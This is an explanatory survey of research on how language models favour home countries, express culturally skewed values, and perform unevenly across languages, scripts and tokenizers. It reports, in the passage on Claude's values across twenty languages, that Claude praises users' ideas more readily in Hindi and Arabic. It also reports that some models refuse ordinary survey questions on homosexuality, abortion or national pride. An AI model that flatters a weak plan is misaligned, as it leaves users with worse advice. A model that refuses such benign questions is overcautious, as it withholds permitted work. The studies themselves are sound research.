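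The experiment shows that an attitude can affect a model's judgements of fact, but the researchers supplied that attitude, and a model told to adore Putin may just be role-playing. It remains untested whether DeepSeek's own more favourable attitude to Xi makes it accept more falsehoods about him. The experiment also used only one flattering and one hostile claim about each leader, and some were partly matters of opinion, such as Zelensky being the "hero of our time".

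### Questions that name no country

A model could also bring up its home country's viewpoint when nobody has asked about it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, using 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. They removed names, places and dates, so that a story about layoffs at one factory might become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English.

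GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 3 on features such as official slogans and the handling of dissent. A score of 1 on any feature was enough to count as Chinese state propaganda. It scored negative treatment of the United States separately. These are the shares of answers that it flagged:

| | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
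| Propaganda, o3-mini-high | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Anti-American, DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Anti-American, o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The language and script of the question affected the rate of propaganda far more than the choice of model did. OpenAI's model produced propaganda more often in simplified Chinese than DeepSeek's did in traditional Chinese, and in English both rates were close to zero. On international relations in simplified Chinese, GPT-4o flagged 23% of DeepSeek's answers and 17% of OpenAI's. The two models had the same rate on travel in simplified Chinese, about 8%, although Huang and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek's propaganda also reached harmless subjects such as travel.

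The anti-American answers are better evidence that origin matters, since only DeepSeek gave any. They came mostly in response to questions about domestic politics and international relations. When asked about budget disputes, for example, DeepSeek presented American government shutdowns as a failure of democracy in its simplified Chinese answer and as a cautionary tale in its traditional Chinese answer. Its English answer didn't single out any country.

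The researchers aren't neutral in this dispute. Four of the five work at Taiwan AI Labs, which runs a platform for tracking online trolls, and the fifth is at Taiwan's National Defense University. China claims Taiwan as its territory. The researchers' affiliations don't make their counts wrong, but may have influenced what they looked for. They had no category for pro-American or pro-Taiwanese slant, so o3-mini-high could have praised the United States in every answer without being marked as biased.

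The measurement has weaknesses too. The judge came from the same company as one of the two models. One person checked a sample of its labels and confirmed about 80% of the propaganda flags on DeepSeek's answers.

### Country or company?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026) covered 19 models from eight countries, enough to compare companies as well as countries. The researchers simply asked each model, in up to six languages, to describe each of 3,991 political figures. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

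This method avoids asking a model directly for its opinion. But each model graded its own text, so a difference between two models could come from how they grade text as well as how they write it.

The researchers grouped the figures under 61 labels, such as support for human rights or criticism of China. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, while Chinese models were relatively unfavourable to China's critics. American models in English were more favourable than Chinese models in Chinese to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and less favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because this comparison changes both the models' origin and the language, it shows the gap that users in the two countries may encounter but not how much of it comes from the models rather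 than the language.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures who supported progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to supporters of the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was comparatively favourable to supporters of China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues think this difference reflects Alibaba's international ambitions and Baidu's focus on the Chinese market.

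The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports, because nobody measured the creators' ideology. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini, which most people would not guess from the companies' reputations. The researchers also subtracted the average score for each label before comparing regions, so those comparisons can show only relative bias. In Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, the study's co-author Tijl De Bie says that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but could add up because so many people will use these models.

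### How far does home-country favouritism go?

Models don't take their home country's side in every language, and the pattern doesn't hold for models from every country. The Chinese models in Lim and Röttger's study wrote mostly critical or neutral texts about China in English. The French model Mistral didn't favour Macron, and the American model Grok was about as harsh on the United States as on China.

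Models from different Chinese companies also differ from one another. When Bladon and Bent made models choose between countries in invented disputes, Qwen2.5 was the only one of four small Chinese models that clearly favoured China in English after post-training, with odds of about 18 to 1. Baichuan and GLM ended close to neutral, and Yi leaned against China.

Qwen's preference didn't depend on facts about China. Among made-up countries, it favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, while Mistral did the reverse. But when Qwen had to give a reason before choosing, its preference fell to odds of about 2 to 1, and its actual choices split almost evenly. A strong preference in a forced choice may be much weaker in the longer answers that users usually read.

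The results make more sense if two influences are at work. Training text in the language of the prompt sways both American and Chinese models, and some companies' later training tilts their models towards their own country. When someone asks DeepSeek about China in Chinese, both influences favour China. In English they can conflict, so the outcome depends more on the version of the model and the form of the question. This would explain why DeepSeek rated Xi below Macron in one English test but sided with China 60 times out of 60 in another.

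## Whose values do the models express?

A model's answers can favor China politically without reflecting the moral views of most Chinese people. For example, a model could praise Xi Jinping whenever asked about him but answer questions about divorce or raising children much as a liberal American would. Researchers usually check which moral views a model expresses by comparing its survey answers with those of people in different countries.

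### Comparing a model's answers with people's

The World Values Survey is the usual choice. One part of it names 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, and asks people to rate each from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Each person's ratings form a list of numbers, and so do a model's. Cosine similarity, which Waight and colleagues used to match documents, measures how far two such lists point in the same direction. Its general form is

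cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

Here a_i and b_i are the two ratings of item i. The result is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model and two people rate three of the actions like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Homosexuality | Divorce | Parents beating children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Person A | 8 | 6 | 4 |
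| Person B | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The raw ratings give a similarity of 0.95 between the model and A and 0.83 between the model and B. That makes B look close to the model, but only because every rating is a positive number. Researchers can avoid this by first subtracting each respondent's own average. The model's average is 6, so its list becomes 3, 2, −5. A's becomes 2, 0, −2, and B's becomes −1, 1, 0. The similarities are now

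Model and A: (6 + 0 + 10) / (√38 × √8) = 0.92

Model and B: (−3 + 2 + 0) / (√38 × √2) = −0.11

The subtraction also removes any habit of rating everything high or low, so it can hide real disagreement. Somebody who answers 1, 2, 3 and somebody who answers 8, 9, 10 get a perfect similarity of 1, even though one of them condemns nearly everything the other accepts.

### Twenty models and two countries

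*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten American ones, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 19 World Values Survey items and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered 20 times in every combination of language (English or Chinese) and persona (Chinese, American or none). The human answers came from 5,165 people in the two countries for the first survey and 1,032 for the second.

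All 20 models answered more like the Americans than like the Chinese participants. To separate the effect of the participants' nationality from that of the model's origin, Haslett and colleagues fitted a regression:

similarity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂O + b₃(N × O)

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower on average than their similarity to Americans. The gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. The models were closer to Americans even though the analysis compared Chinese participants with the models' answers in Chinese, which raised the similarity somewhat. On the moral foundations survey the gap was smaller, at about 0.175, and the model's origin had no reliable effect on it.

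Language and persona affected how closely models' answers matched participants' answers more than the model's country of origin did, but not enough to close the gap between American and Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey, asking in the participant's own language raised similarity by 0.042, using a persona of the participant's nationality raised it by 0.038, and using a model from the participant's country raised it by 0.008. Switching from English to Chinese adds a language match for the Chinese participants and removes one for the Americans, so it narrows the gap by about 0.084 (twice 0.042), which is less than a third of the total.

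A few subjects account for much of the difference. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and found corporal punishment and claiming undeserved government benefits less justifiable. The Chinese models were slightly more permissive about homosexuality, on average, than the American ones. In the moral foundations survey, removing the statements about care, which Americans and models rated very highly, cut the gap by about a third.

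Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, refused at least one World Values Survey question all 20 times they were asked it, so the main figures for that survey cover only 15 models. On the moral foundations survey, the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, but every model's answers tilted much more towards Americans.

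Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the cause. They suggest the large amount of English text on the web, post-training that rewards harmlessness (which is close to "care"), and the possibility that Chinese companies trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. The loss of cultural content in post-training may also contribute by leaving little to counteract these influences.

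### Is it America in particular?

A study that compares a model with only the United States and one other country could class it as American even if its answers were closest to Sweden's. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4 with 90 countries on the 55 World Values Survey items that countries disagree about most. Claude's answers correlated best with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya came last, at 0.28. The margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap a good deal, so the exact order means little, but it is fairly clear that Claude's answers are closer to those of countries near the top of the ranking than to those near the bottom.

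On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of the national averages. It always gave homosexuality a 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, which makes answers at the end of a scale sound more unusual than they are. Many people would answer 10, but a national average can reach 10 only if everyone does. The finding is more informative where Claude didn't pick the end of the scale. On a ten-point question about income equality, it answered 2, while national averages ran from 4.4 to 9.4.

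People seldom ask a chatbot to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood also turned each item into a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just come out. Claude usually set out several views and then leaned towards one of them. Adding a sentence that said the user was writing from one of twelve countries, such as Egypt or Japan, left the position behind the advice unchanged in three-quarters of the comparisons. Claude deferred to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of its replies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies itself, though a person who scored 40 of them agreed with it closely.

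Whether this is a fault depends on what the parent in Cairo wants. Some parents want advice that considers how the grandparents will react, while others may be asking a chatbot because everyone around them thinks alike.

Pourdavood suspects that the cause is Claude's "constitution", the written principles that Anthropic trains it to follow. A principle such as choosing the least discriminatory answer would push a model to the tolerant end of a tolerance scale. But Pourdavood could not compare Claude with a version trained without the constitution, and the Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study leaned the same way even though they were not trained to follow it.

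### Does a model become more Chinese in Chinese?

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study measured two dimensions that cultural psychologists use to compare East Asia with the West. Social orientation runs from independent (putting personal goals first) to interdependent (putting the group first), and cognitive style runs from analytic (relying on formal logic and fixed traits) to holistic (relying on context). GPT's answers were more interdependent and more holistic in Chinese than in English, and Baidu's ERNIE showed the same pattern.

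*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, in versions that are now old, completed every measure 100 times each in English and Chinese. When choosing a pair of circles to represent a person and their family or colleagues, the models picked pairs with more overlap in Chinese. In English, they more often judged correctly that "cigarettes are healthy" follows logically from "all things made of plants are healthy" and "cigarettes are made of plants." They gave higher odds in Chinese that two fighting kindergarteners would one day be lovers.

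The difference also affected practical advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT helped an insurance company choose a slogan. It preferred one about "your future, your peace of mind" in English and one about the family's future in Chinese.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that this is a general tendency. Lu and colleagues used 4 to 12 items per task, and running the same four items 100 times gives a precise result for those items but doesn't show how models would respond to others. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Across the eight models, language made no reliable difference in any experiment, though GPT's answers changed with the language in two experiments and ERNIE's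 in one.

Sun and Wang's criticism is a fair reason not to generalise from two models, but it doesn't clearly refute the study. They couldn't obtain the original items, so they tested different ones. In one experiment they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. This could hide an effect of language, because Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also made the models justify every answer, which may itself weaken a skew. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China shrank a great deal when it had to give a reason first. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish the criticism on the grounds that it didn't fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

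Kan, He and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that a model's country of origin shapes the values it expresses. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, they report that Western models consistently put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. They attribute this difference to pretraining followed by training on human feedback.

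### How can all of these be true?

The studies' headline claims conflict much more than their findings do. In a hypothetical example, Americans average 3 and Chinese people 5.5 on a 1-to-7 scale for putting the group first. An American model scores 3.0 in English and 3.6 in Chinese, and a Chinese model scores 3.3 in English and 3.9 in Chinese. Comparing each model's scores across languages shows that it becomes more Chinese in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues reported. Comparing the two models with each other shows that the Chinese model puts more weight on the group, as Kan and colleagues found. Comparing the models with people, as Haslett and colleagues did, would show that both models are closer to Americans in both languages.

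The studies also covered different topics. Much of the gap that Haslett and colleagues found comes from questions about sex, punishment and care, whereas Lu and colleagues asked about loyalty to a group and styles of reasoning. A model could easily give liberal answers about casual sex and still recommend the slogan about the family. Kan and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the 20-model study, in which origin made little difference. Their short workshop paper should count for less than a study of 20 models and thousands of human answers. Still, a survey mainly about harmony might well find a larger effect of origin than one about divorce.

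### Can a survey measure a model's values at all?

All of this assumes that a model's answers to a survey are stable enough to interpret. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the answer in words instead of a number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which a model chose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another. Its main findings didn't hold when the model could also answer that it had no preference.

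In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) use the problem to directly challenge the finding of Western bias. They dispute a widely cited study by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, which placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. This map reduces ten survey questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, to two coordinates, one running from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues found the models near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries and attributed this to the models' training data.

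Nguyen and Ahmad put the same ten questions, in English, to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. A model's answer to a question can vary because of random sampling or because of the wording of the prompt, and they measured each. They ran one prompt with ten random seeds, and then tried 30 versions of the instructions, in three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent. They compared this noise with the differences between models:

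NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) has the standard deviations of one model's answers across seeds and across prompts in its numerator, and the standard deviation of all the models' average answers, σ_culture, in its denominator. When the NSR is above 1, the noise in one model's answer exceeds the typical difference between models. The NSR was above 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that produced a usable figure. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six questions out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

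Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.1. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused too many questions. Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) refused those about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused the one about national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish cultures, so the more carefully a company trains its model to avoid controversy, the less researchers can learn about it from such a survey.

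Nguyen and Ahmad still found a Western tilt. All ten models that they could place landed in the self-expressive half of the map, and the models' average position was within 0.4 units of the one Tao and colleagues had reported. But Nguyen and Ahmad reject training text as the explanation. If it were responsible, they argue, models trained for other regions should move towards those regions, but the three Chinese Qwen models stayed firmly in the self-expressive half. They therefore attribute the bias largely to the instrument, which consists of ten questions in English whose answers researchers reduce to two dimensions.

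### What survives the challenge

The ratio adds the two kinds of noise together, which overstates their combined size if they are independent, because independent variation partly cancels out. For example, if each is 0.6 and the differences between models come to 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula for independent errors, √(0.6² + 0.6²), gives 0.85. Some of the 49 failures could therefore be passes.

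σ_culture measures how much the models differ from one another, not how much they differ from people. If all the models are close together on the map, the ratio is high, even if they are all very far from Nigeria. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to call one model more Western than another, but it gives little reason to doubt that all of them are fairly Western.

The case against the training-data explanation isn't strong either. When a model refuses to answer, we can't tell which values its training would have led it to express. The Qwen models may have learned from a great deal of English text as well as Chinese, and they answered these questions in English, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge.

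Ten English questions also cannot be the whole cause of the tilt, because other studies found it without them. Haslett and colleagues used 55 items across two surveys and found it in Chinese as well as English, and Pourdavood found it in advice as well as ratings. But Haslett and colleagues used only one basic wording for each survey. A gap of 0.30 would probably remain if the wording changed, but an effect of 0.03 might disappear or reverse. Claims that a model's values are Dutch rather than American, or that they have shifted slightly since the last version, need far more checks with different wordings than most studies report.

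### Do better language skills bring local values?

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model that writes better Danish, for example, also expresses more Danish values. They asked each model, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, to imagine how a group of people would respond to a topic. They did not name a country or ask for the model's own opinions. They counted the imagined answers for and against, then correlated the shares in favour with those in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

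Rystrøm and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models with higher scores on language tests agreed more closely with local values in all four languages studied (Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese). In OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, this was true only in English. The relationship was negative in Dutch and unreliable in Danish and Portuguese. Each family had only three models, so one unusual model could change its trend. The published version of the paper adds the Allen Institute's OLMo models, which also showed no consistent relationship. How consistently a model answered predicted its agreement with local values better than its language skills did, but even the best correlation was only about 0.4.

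Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the imagined people held values closer to American than to local ones. Five of the six Gemma and OpenAI models leaned American in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Dutch and Danish are each spoken mainly in one country, so ambiguity about which country the user meant can't easily explain the American lean.

When asked to imagine other people, models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere, according to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that Dolan (2026) describes. On factual questions, *MSQA* (2026) reports that strong multilingual performance can hide poor knowledge of local culture.

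### Claude's manner in twenty languages

Surveys and invented dilemmas don't show how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic has access to real conversations, and its *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample draws equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and on the 20 languages most common on Anthropic's app. Claude labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. Anthropic then reduced these values to four scales based on which ones tended to occur together, while controlling for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

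| Scale | Where Claude leaned furthest each way |
|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Deference in Arabic, caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth in Hindi and Arabic, rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Candour here means being open about errors and uncertainty, and execution means producing a polished, confident result. Claude's responses in different languages differed most on warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to joke and praise the user's ideas, while in English and Russian it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is.

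These scales mostly describe Claude's manner, so they don't conflict with Pourdavood's finding that its moral positions hardly change, because a warm reply and a stern one can recommend the same thing. But manner still matters. If Claude praises a weak plan in Hindi and points out its flaws in Russian, the Hindi speaker gets worse advice.

The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder points out that the labels were assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out a bias in how it labelled different languages. If Sonnet detects politeness more readily in Hindi than in Russian, for example, some of the measured difference between the two languages comes from the labelling. The controls may also miss differences between the people who write in each language.

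Anthropic doesn't know what causes the variation. It suggests that its training may work less well in languages with little data, or that the text in some languages may come disproportionately from professional writing. It also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, because conversational norms differ and Hindi speakers may prefer a warmer reply. The study included no comparison with Hindi speakers and no survey of what they wanted, so it can't show whether the warmer replies are polite or flattering.

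## How well do models know other countries and write their languages?

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models know the same facts in every language. Its test, XNationQA, covers 1,760 facts about Japan, India, China, Germany, Spain, Russia, Mexico, the United States and Britain. The facts are when their wars began, when their leaders were born, and where their national parks and UNESCO World Heritage sites are. Each question has four wordings in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 multiple-choice questions. One asks which part of China the Wuyi Mountains National Park is in. The right answer is Fujian, and the three wrong ones are other Chinese regions picked at random.

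The models are old by now, and GPT-4 did best of the eight. These are its average scores in the languages that the researchers call Western and non-Western:

| Subject | English, German, Spanish, Russian | Hindi, Japanese, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage sites | 95% | 87% |
| National parks | 94% | 73% |
| Wars | 70% | 59% |
| Leaders | 61% | 48% |

Some smaller models had much wider gaps. Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, placed 93% of heritage sites correctly in English and 20% in Hindi, which is worse than guessing. Two versions of Qwen3 also did better in the Western languages, although their developer is Chinese.

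Part of the gap may come from the translations. Google Translate translated the question templates, and GPT-4 translated the names and answer options. Language experts rated samples of the questions for grammar and fluency, giving the German ones 4.85 out of 5 and the Chinese ones 4.41. A model may recognise a Mexican park by its Spanish name but not by an odd Chinese translation.

Tanwar and colleagues also calculated how many of the facts that a model knew in any language it knew in all seven. If C_l is the set of facts known in language l, this share is

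TC = |C_1 ∩ C_2 ∩ … ∩ C_7| / |C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_7|

GPT-4's share was 63% for heritage sites and 28% for leaders. The figure for leaders probably understates how consistent its knowledge is across languages. The test gave GPT-4 only one wording of each question, and a model that guessed in all seven languages would be right at least once for 87% of the facts. A lucky guess in one language counts as a fact that the model knows in that language but not in the others.

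The gap between languages didn't extend to knowledge of countries. GPT-4 scored nearly 80% on China and India, about the same as on the United States, and models often scored higher on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain. Such comparisons are rough, because one country's list of wars or parks may be more obscure than another's. But GPT-4 did much better on American leaders, picking the right birth year for 81% of them and for 46% of Japanese and Mexican ones. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models generally answered questions about daily life in the United States better than questions about Spain, even in Spanish.

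### Dishes, drinks and names

Users seldom offer a model four answers to choose from. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, used sentences based on social media posts with a word missing, in nine Asian languages including Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu and Gujarati. One Korean sentence means "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ____", and the missing word is a drink. The researchers collected 19,530 names of dishes, drinks, people, places, authors and sports clubs, and labelled each as local or Western. They then compared how probable a model found each local and each Western name as the missing word:

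Bias score = (pairs in which the Western name is more probable) / (all pairs of one local and one Western name)

A score of 50% means no preference, and a model that handled the sentence correctly should score close to 0. Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Cohere's Aya Expanse mostly scored between 30% and 40%. Mentioning Korea made surprisingly little difference, since their scores were only slightly higher on neutral sentences such as "I'm definitely eating ____ today".

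The score doesn't show what a model would write, because a model could give the Western name a higher probability in a third of the pairs and still rank a Korean drink first. The method also multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, which tends to penalise names that the model splits into many tokens. Naous and colleagues found that models did better in languages whose script had more tokens of its own. This may be one reason Qwen2.5 did best in Japanese and Korean as well as Chinese.

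A second test didn't show a general preference for the West. The researchers put different names into the same sentence and asked the models whether it was positive or negative. Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western names with negative feelings, and Qwen often associated Asian names with positive ones.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, had seven models write short texts in 13 languages, for example about a person from China having dinner. In one text in Chinese, a Mr Zhang orders Peking duck and sweet and sour pork, while in one in Arabic, a woman called Anna eats rice and grilled meat. The researchers counted the items that a public database links to the relevant country, and found that models tended to show more cultural awareness in English. However, counting famous national dishes can reward clichés, and rice and grilled meat is also a plausible dinner in China.

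### When sources in different languages disagree

An assistant that searches the web may find one claim in English and a conflicting one in Russian. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested which claim each of 12 models would repeat. They gave each model news articles in two languages and added two conflicting sentences about something invented. In one example, an English article names John Delcroft as the original singer of the band Cinderfax, while a Chinese article names John Ashwren. They then swapped the languages of the two articles. A model that answers "Ashwren" the first time and "Delcroft" the second has followed the Chinese article both times.

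The models rarely mentioned the conflict. With about 1,000 words of news, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials, and with 25,000 words it did so in 2,385. The prompt told the models to answer with only the full name, which discouraged them from pointing out a problem. Without that instruction, they reported more conflicts but still missed the large majority of them.

Language decided the answer in at most about a tenth of cases. When it did, the models strongly disfavoured Russian. In the longest texts, the estimated odds of choosing Chinese over Russian were between 13 and 65 to 1. The preference for Chinese over English was much smaller and less certain, and it disappeared in the shortest texts.

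Models from China and Western countries showed a similar pattern. It was somewhat stronger in the Chinese models, which also had a slight bias against English that the Western models lacked. Models also tended to favour information in the language of the question.

The cause is unclear. The models didn't have the same difficulty finding answers when all the text was in Russian. A non-Latin script can't explain the result either, since Chinese also uses one. Östling and Kurfalı machine-translated all their articles from English, so models might treat original Russian journalism differently. Most of the models were also small, and those that could reason step by step ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

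### What a sentence costs

Providers charge by the token, and the software that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, needs more of them in some languages than in others. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured the difference with 1,997 sentences of English news and professional translations of them:

Premium = (tokens in the translation) / (tokens in the English original)

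| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 14.32 |

There is some home advantage. DeepSeek has the lowest premium for Chinese, and Mistral has the lowest for French. But Mistral also has the lowest for Arabic, and Google's Gemma has the lowest for Hindi and Khmer. Part of the premium comes from the length of the text rather than the tokenizer. The French translations had 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, and OpenAI's tokenizer used 1.15 times as many tokens per character for French, which together give its French premium of 1.36.

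A high premium makes answers slower and more expensive, and it reduces how much text fits into the model's input. An input limit of 128,000 tokens holds 24% to 37% less content in French than in English.

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, worked out what this could mean for an Indian business. They estimated the monthly cost of 100,000 customer-service chats from list prices on 5 November 2026, in thousands of rupees:

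| Language | GPT-4o | DeepSeek Flash | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Hindi | 89.1 | 19.1 | 4.7 |
| Marathi | 102.8 | 20.4 | 5.0 |
| Odia | 283.6 | 37.9 | 5.1 |

Odia costs five times as much as English with GPT-4o, but 1.4 times as much with the model from India's Sarvam AI. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of language, since Odia on DeepSeek is cheaper than English on GPT-4o.

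Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, which a tokenizer built for Indian scripts can handle less efficiently. In nine languages, the older Sarvam-1 tokenizer used 55% to 86% more tokens for Latin letters than for the native script. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Latin letters cut the count by roughly half or more.

Tokenizers can differ widely on African languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a token premium of 7.36 for languages in the Ethiopic script with OpenAI's tokenizer and 2.47 with Gemma 4's.

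Token counts don't directly measure answer quality. Serval cites a study by Lundin and others in which models were less accurate in African languages that needed more tokens per word. Those languages may also have less training text, which could explain both the higher token counts and the lower accuracy.

### Stray characters and the wrong variety

Models sometimes put a word from the wrong language into a reply. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested for this with translation tasks designed to provoke it. Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion weights) put stray Chinese or Japanese characters into 2.3% of its replies and stray Latin letters into 5.1%. The figures were 0.7% and 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.6% and 0.7% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 produced no stray Chinese or Japanese characters, and put stray Latin letters into 0.35% of its replies. Most of the researchers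 work at Alibaba, so they had no obvious reason to overstate Qwen's errors.

They also found a partial explanation in the way a model scores each possible next token:

score_i = |h| × |e_i| × cos(h, e_i)

Here h is the vector that represents the text so far, and e_i is the vector that the model stores for token i. The cosine measures how well the token fits. But the score also grows with |e_i|, the length of the token's vector, which gives tokens with longer vectors an advantage. In a smaller Qwen3 model, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with little training text. When the model was at risk of slipping into the wrong language, a token in the right language was almost always among its top three choices. The advantage can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, because tokens in both languages tend to have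 long vectors.

A model can also give the right answer in the wrong language. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) reports that Qwen3 usually reasons in English when the question is in a language other than English, Chinese or Russian. After reasoning in English, it sometimes answers a German question with "green" instead of "grün".

The wrong variety of a language is harder to spot than the wrong language. Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *P3B3*, wrote 74 conversations in Portuguese that could come from either Portugal or Brazil. One user, whose car is being repaired, asks about other ways to travel. A Brazilian would call a bus an *ônibus* and a Portuguese person an *autocarro*. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European):

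| Model | Variety not specified | Told to use European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 (Brazil) | 8.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio 8B (Portugal) | 12.7 | 46.6 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 16.1 | 86.3 |
| EuroLLM 22B (Europe) | 22.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B (Portugal) | 91.2 | 95.9 |

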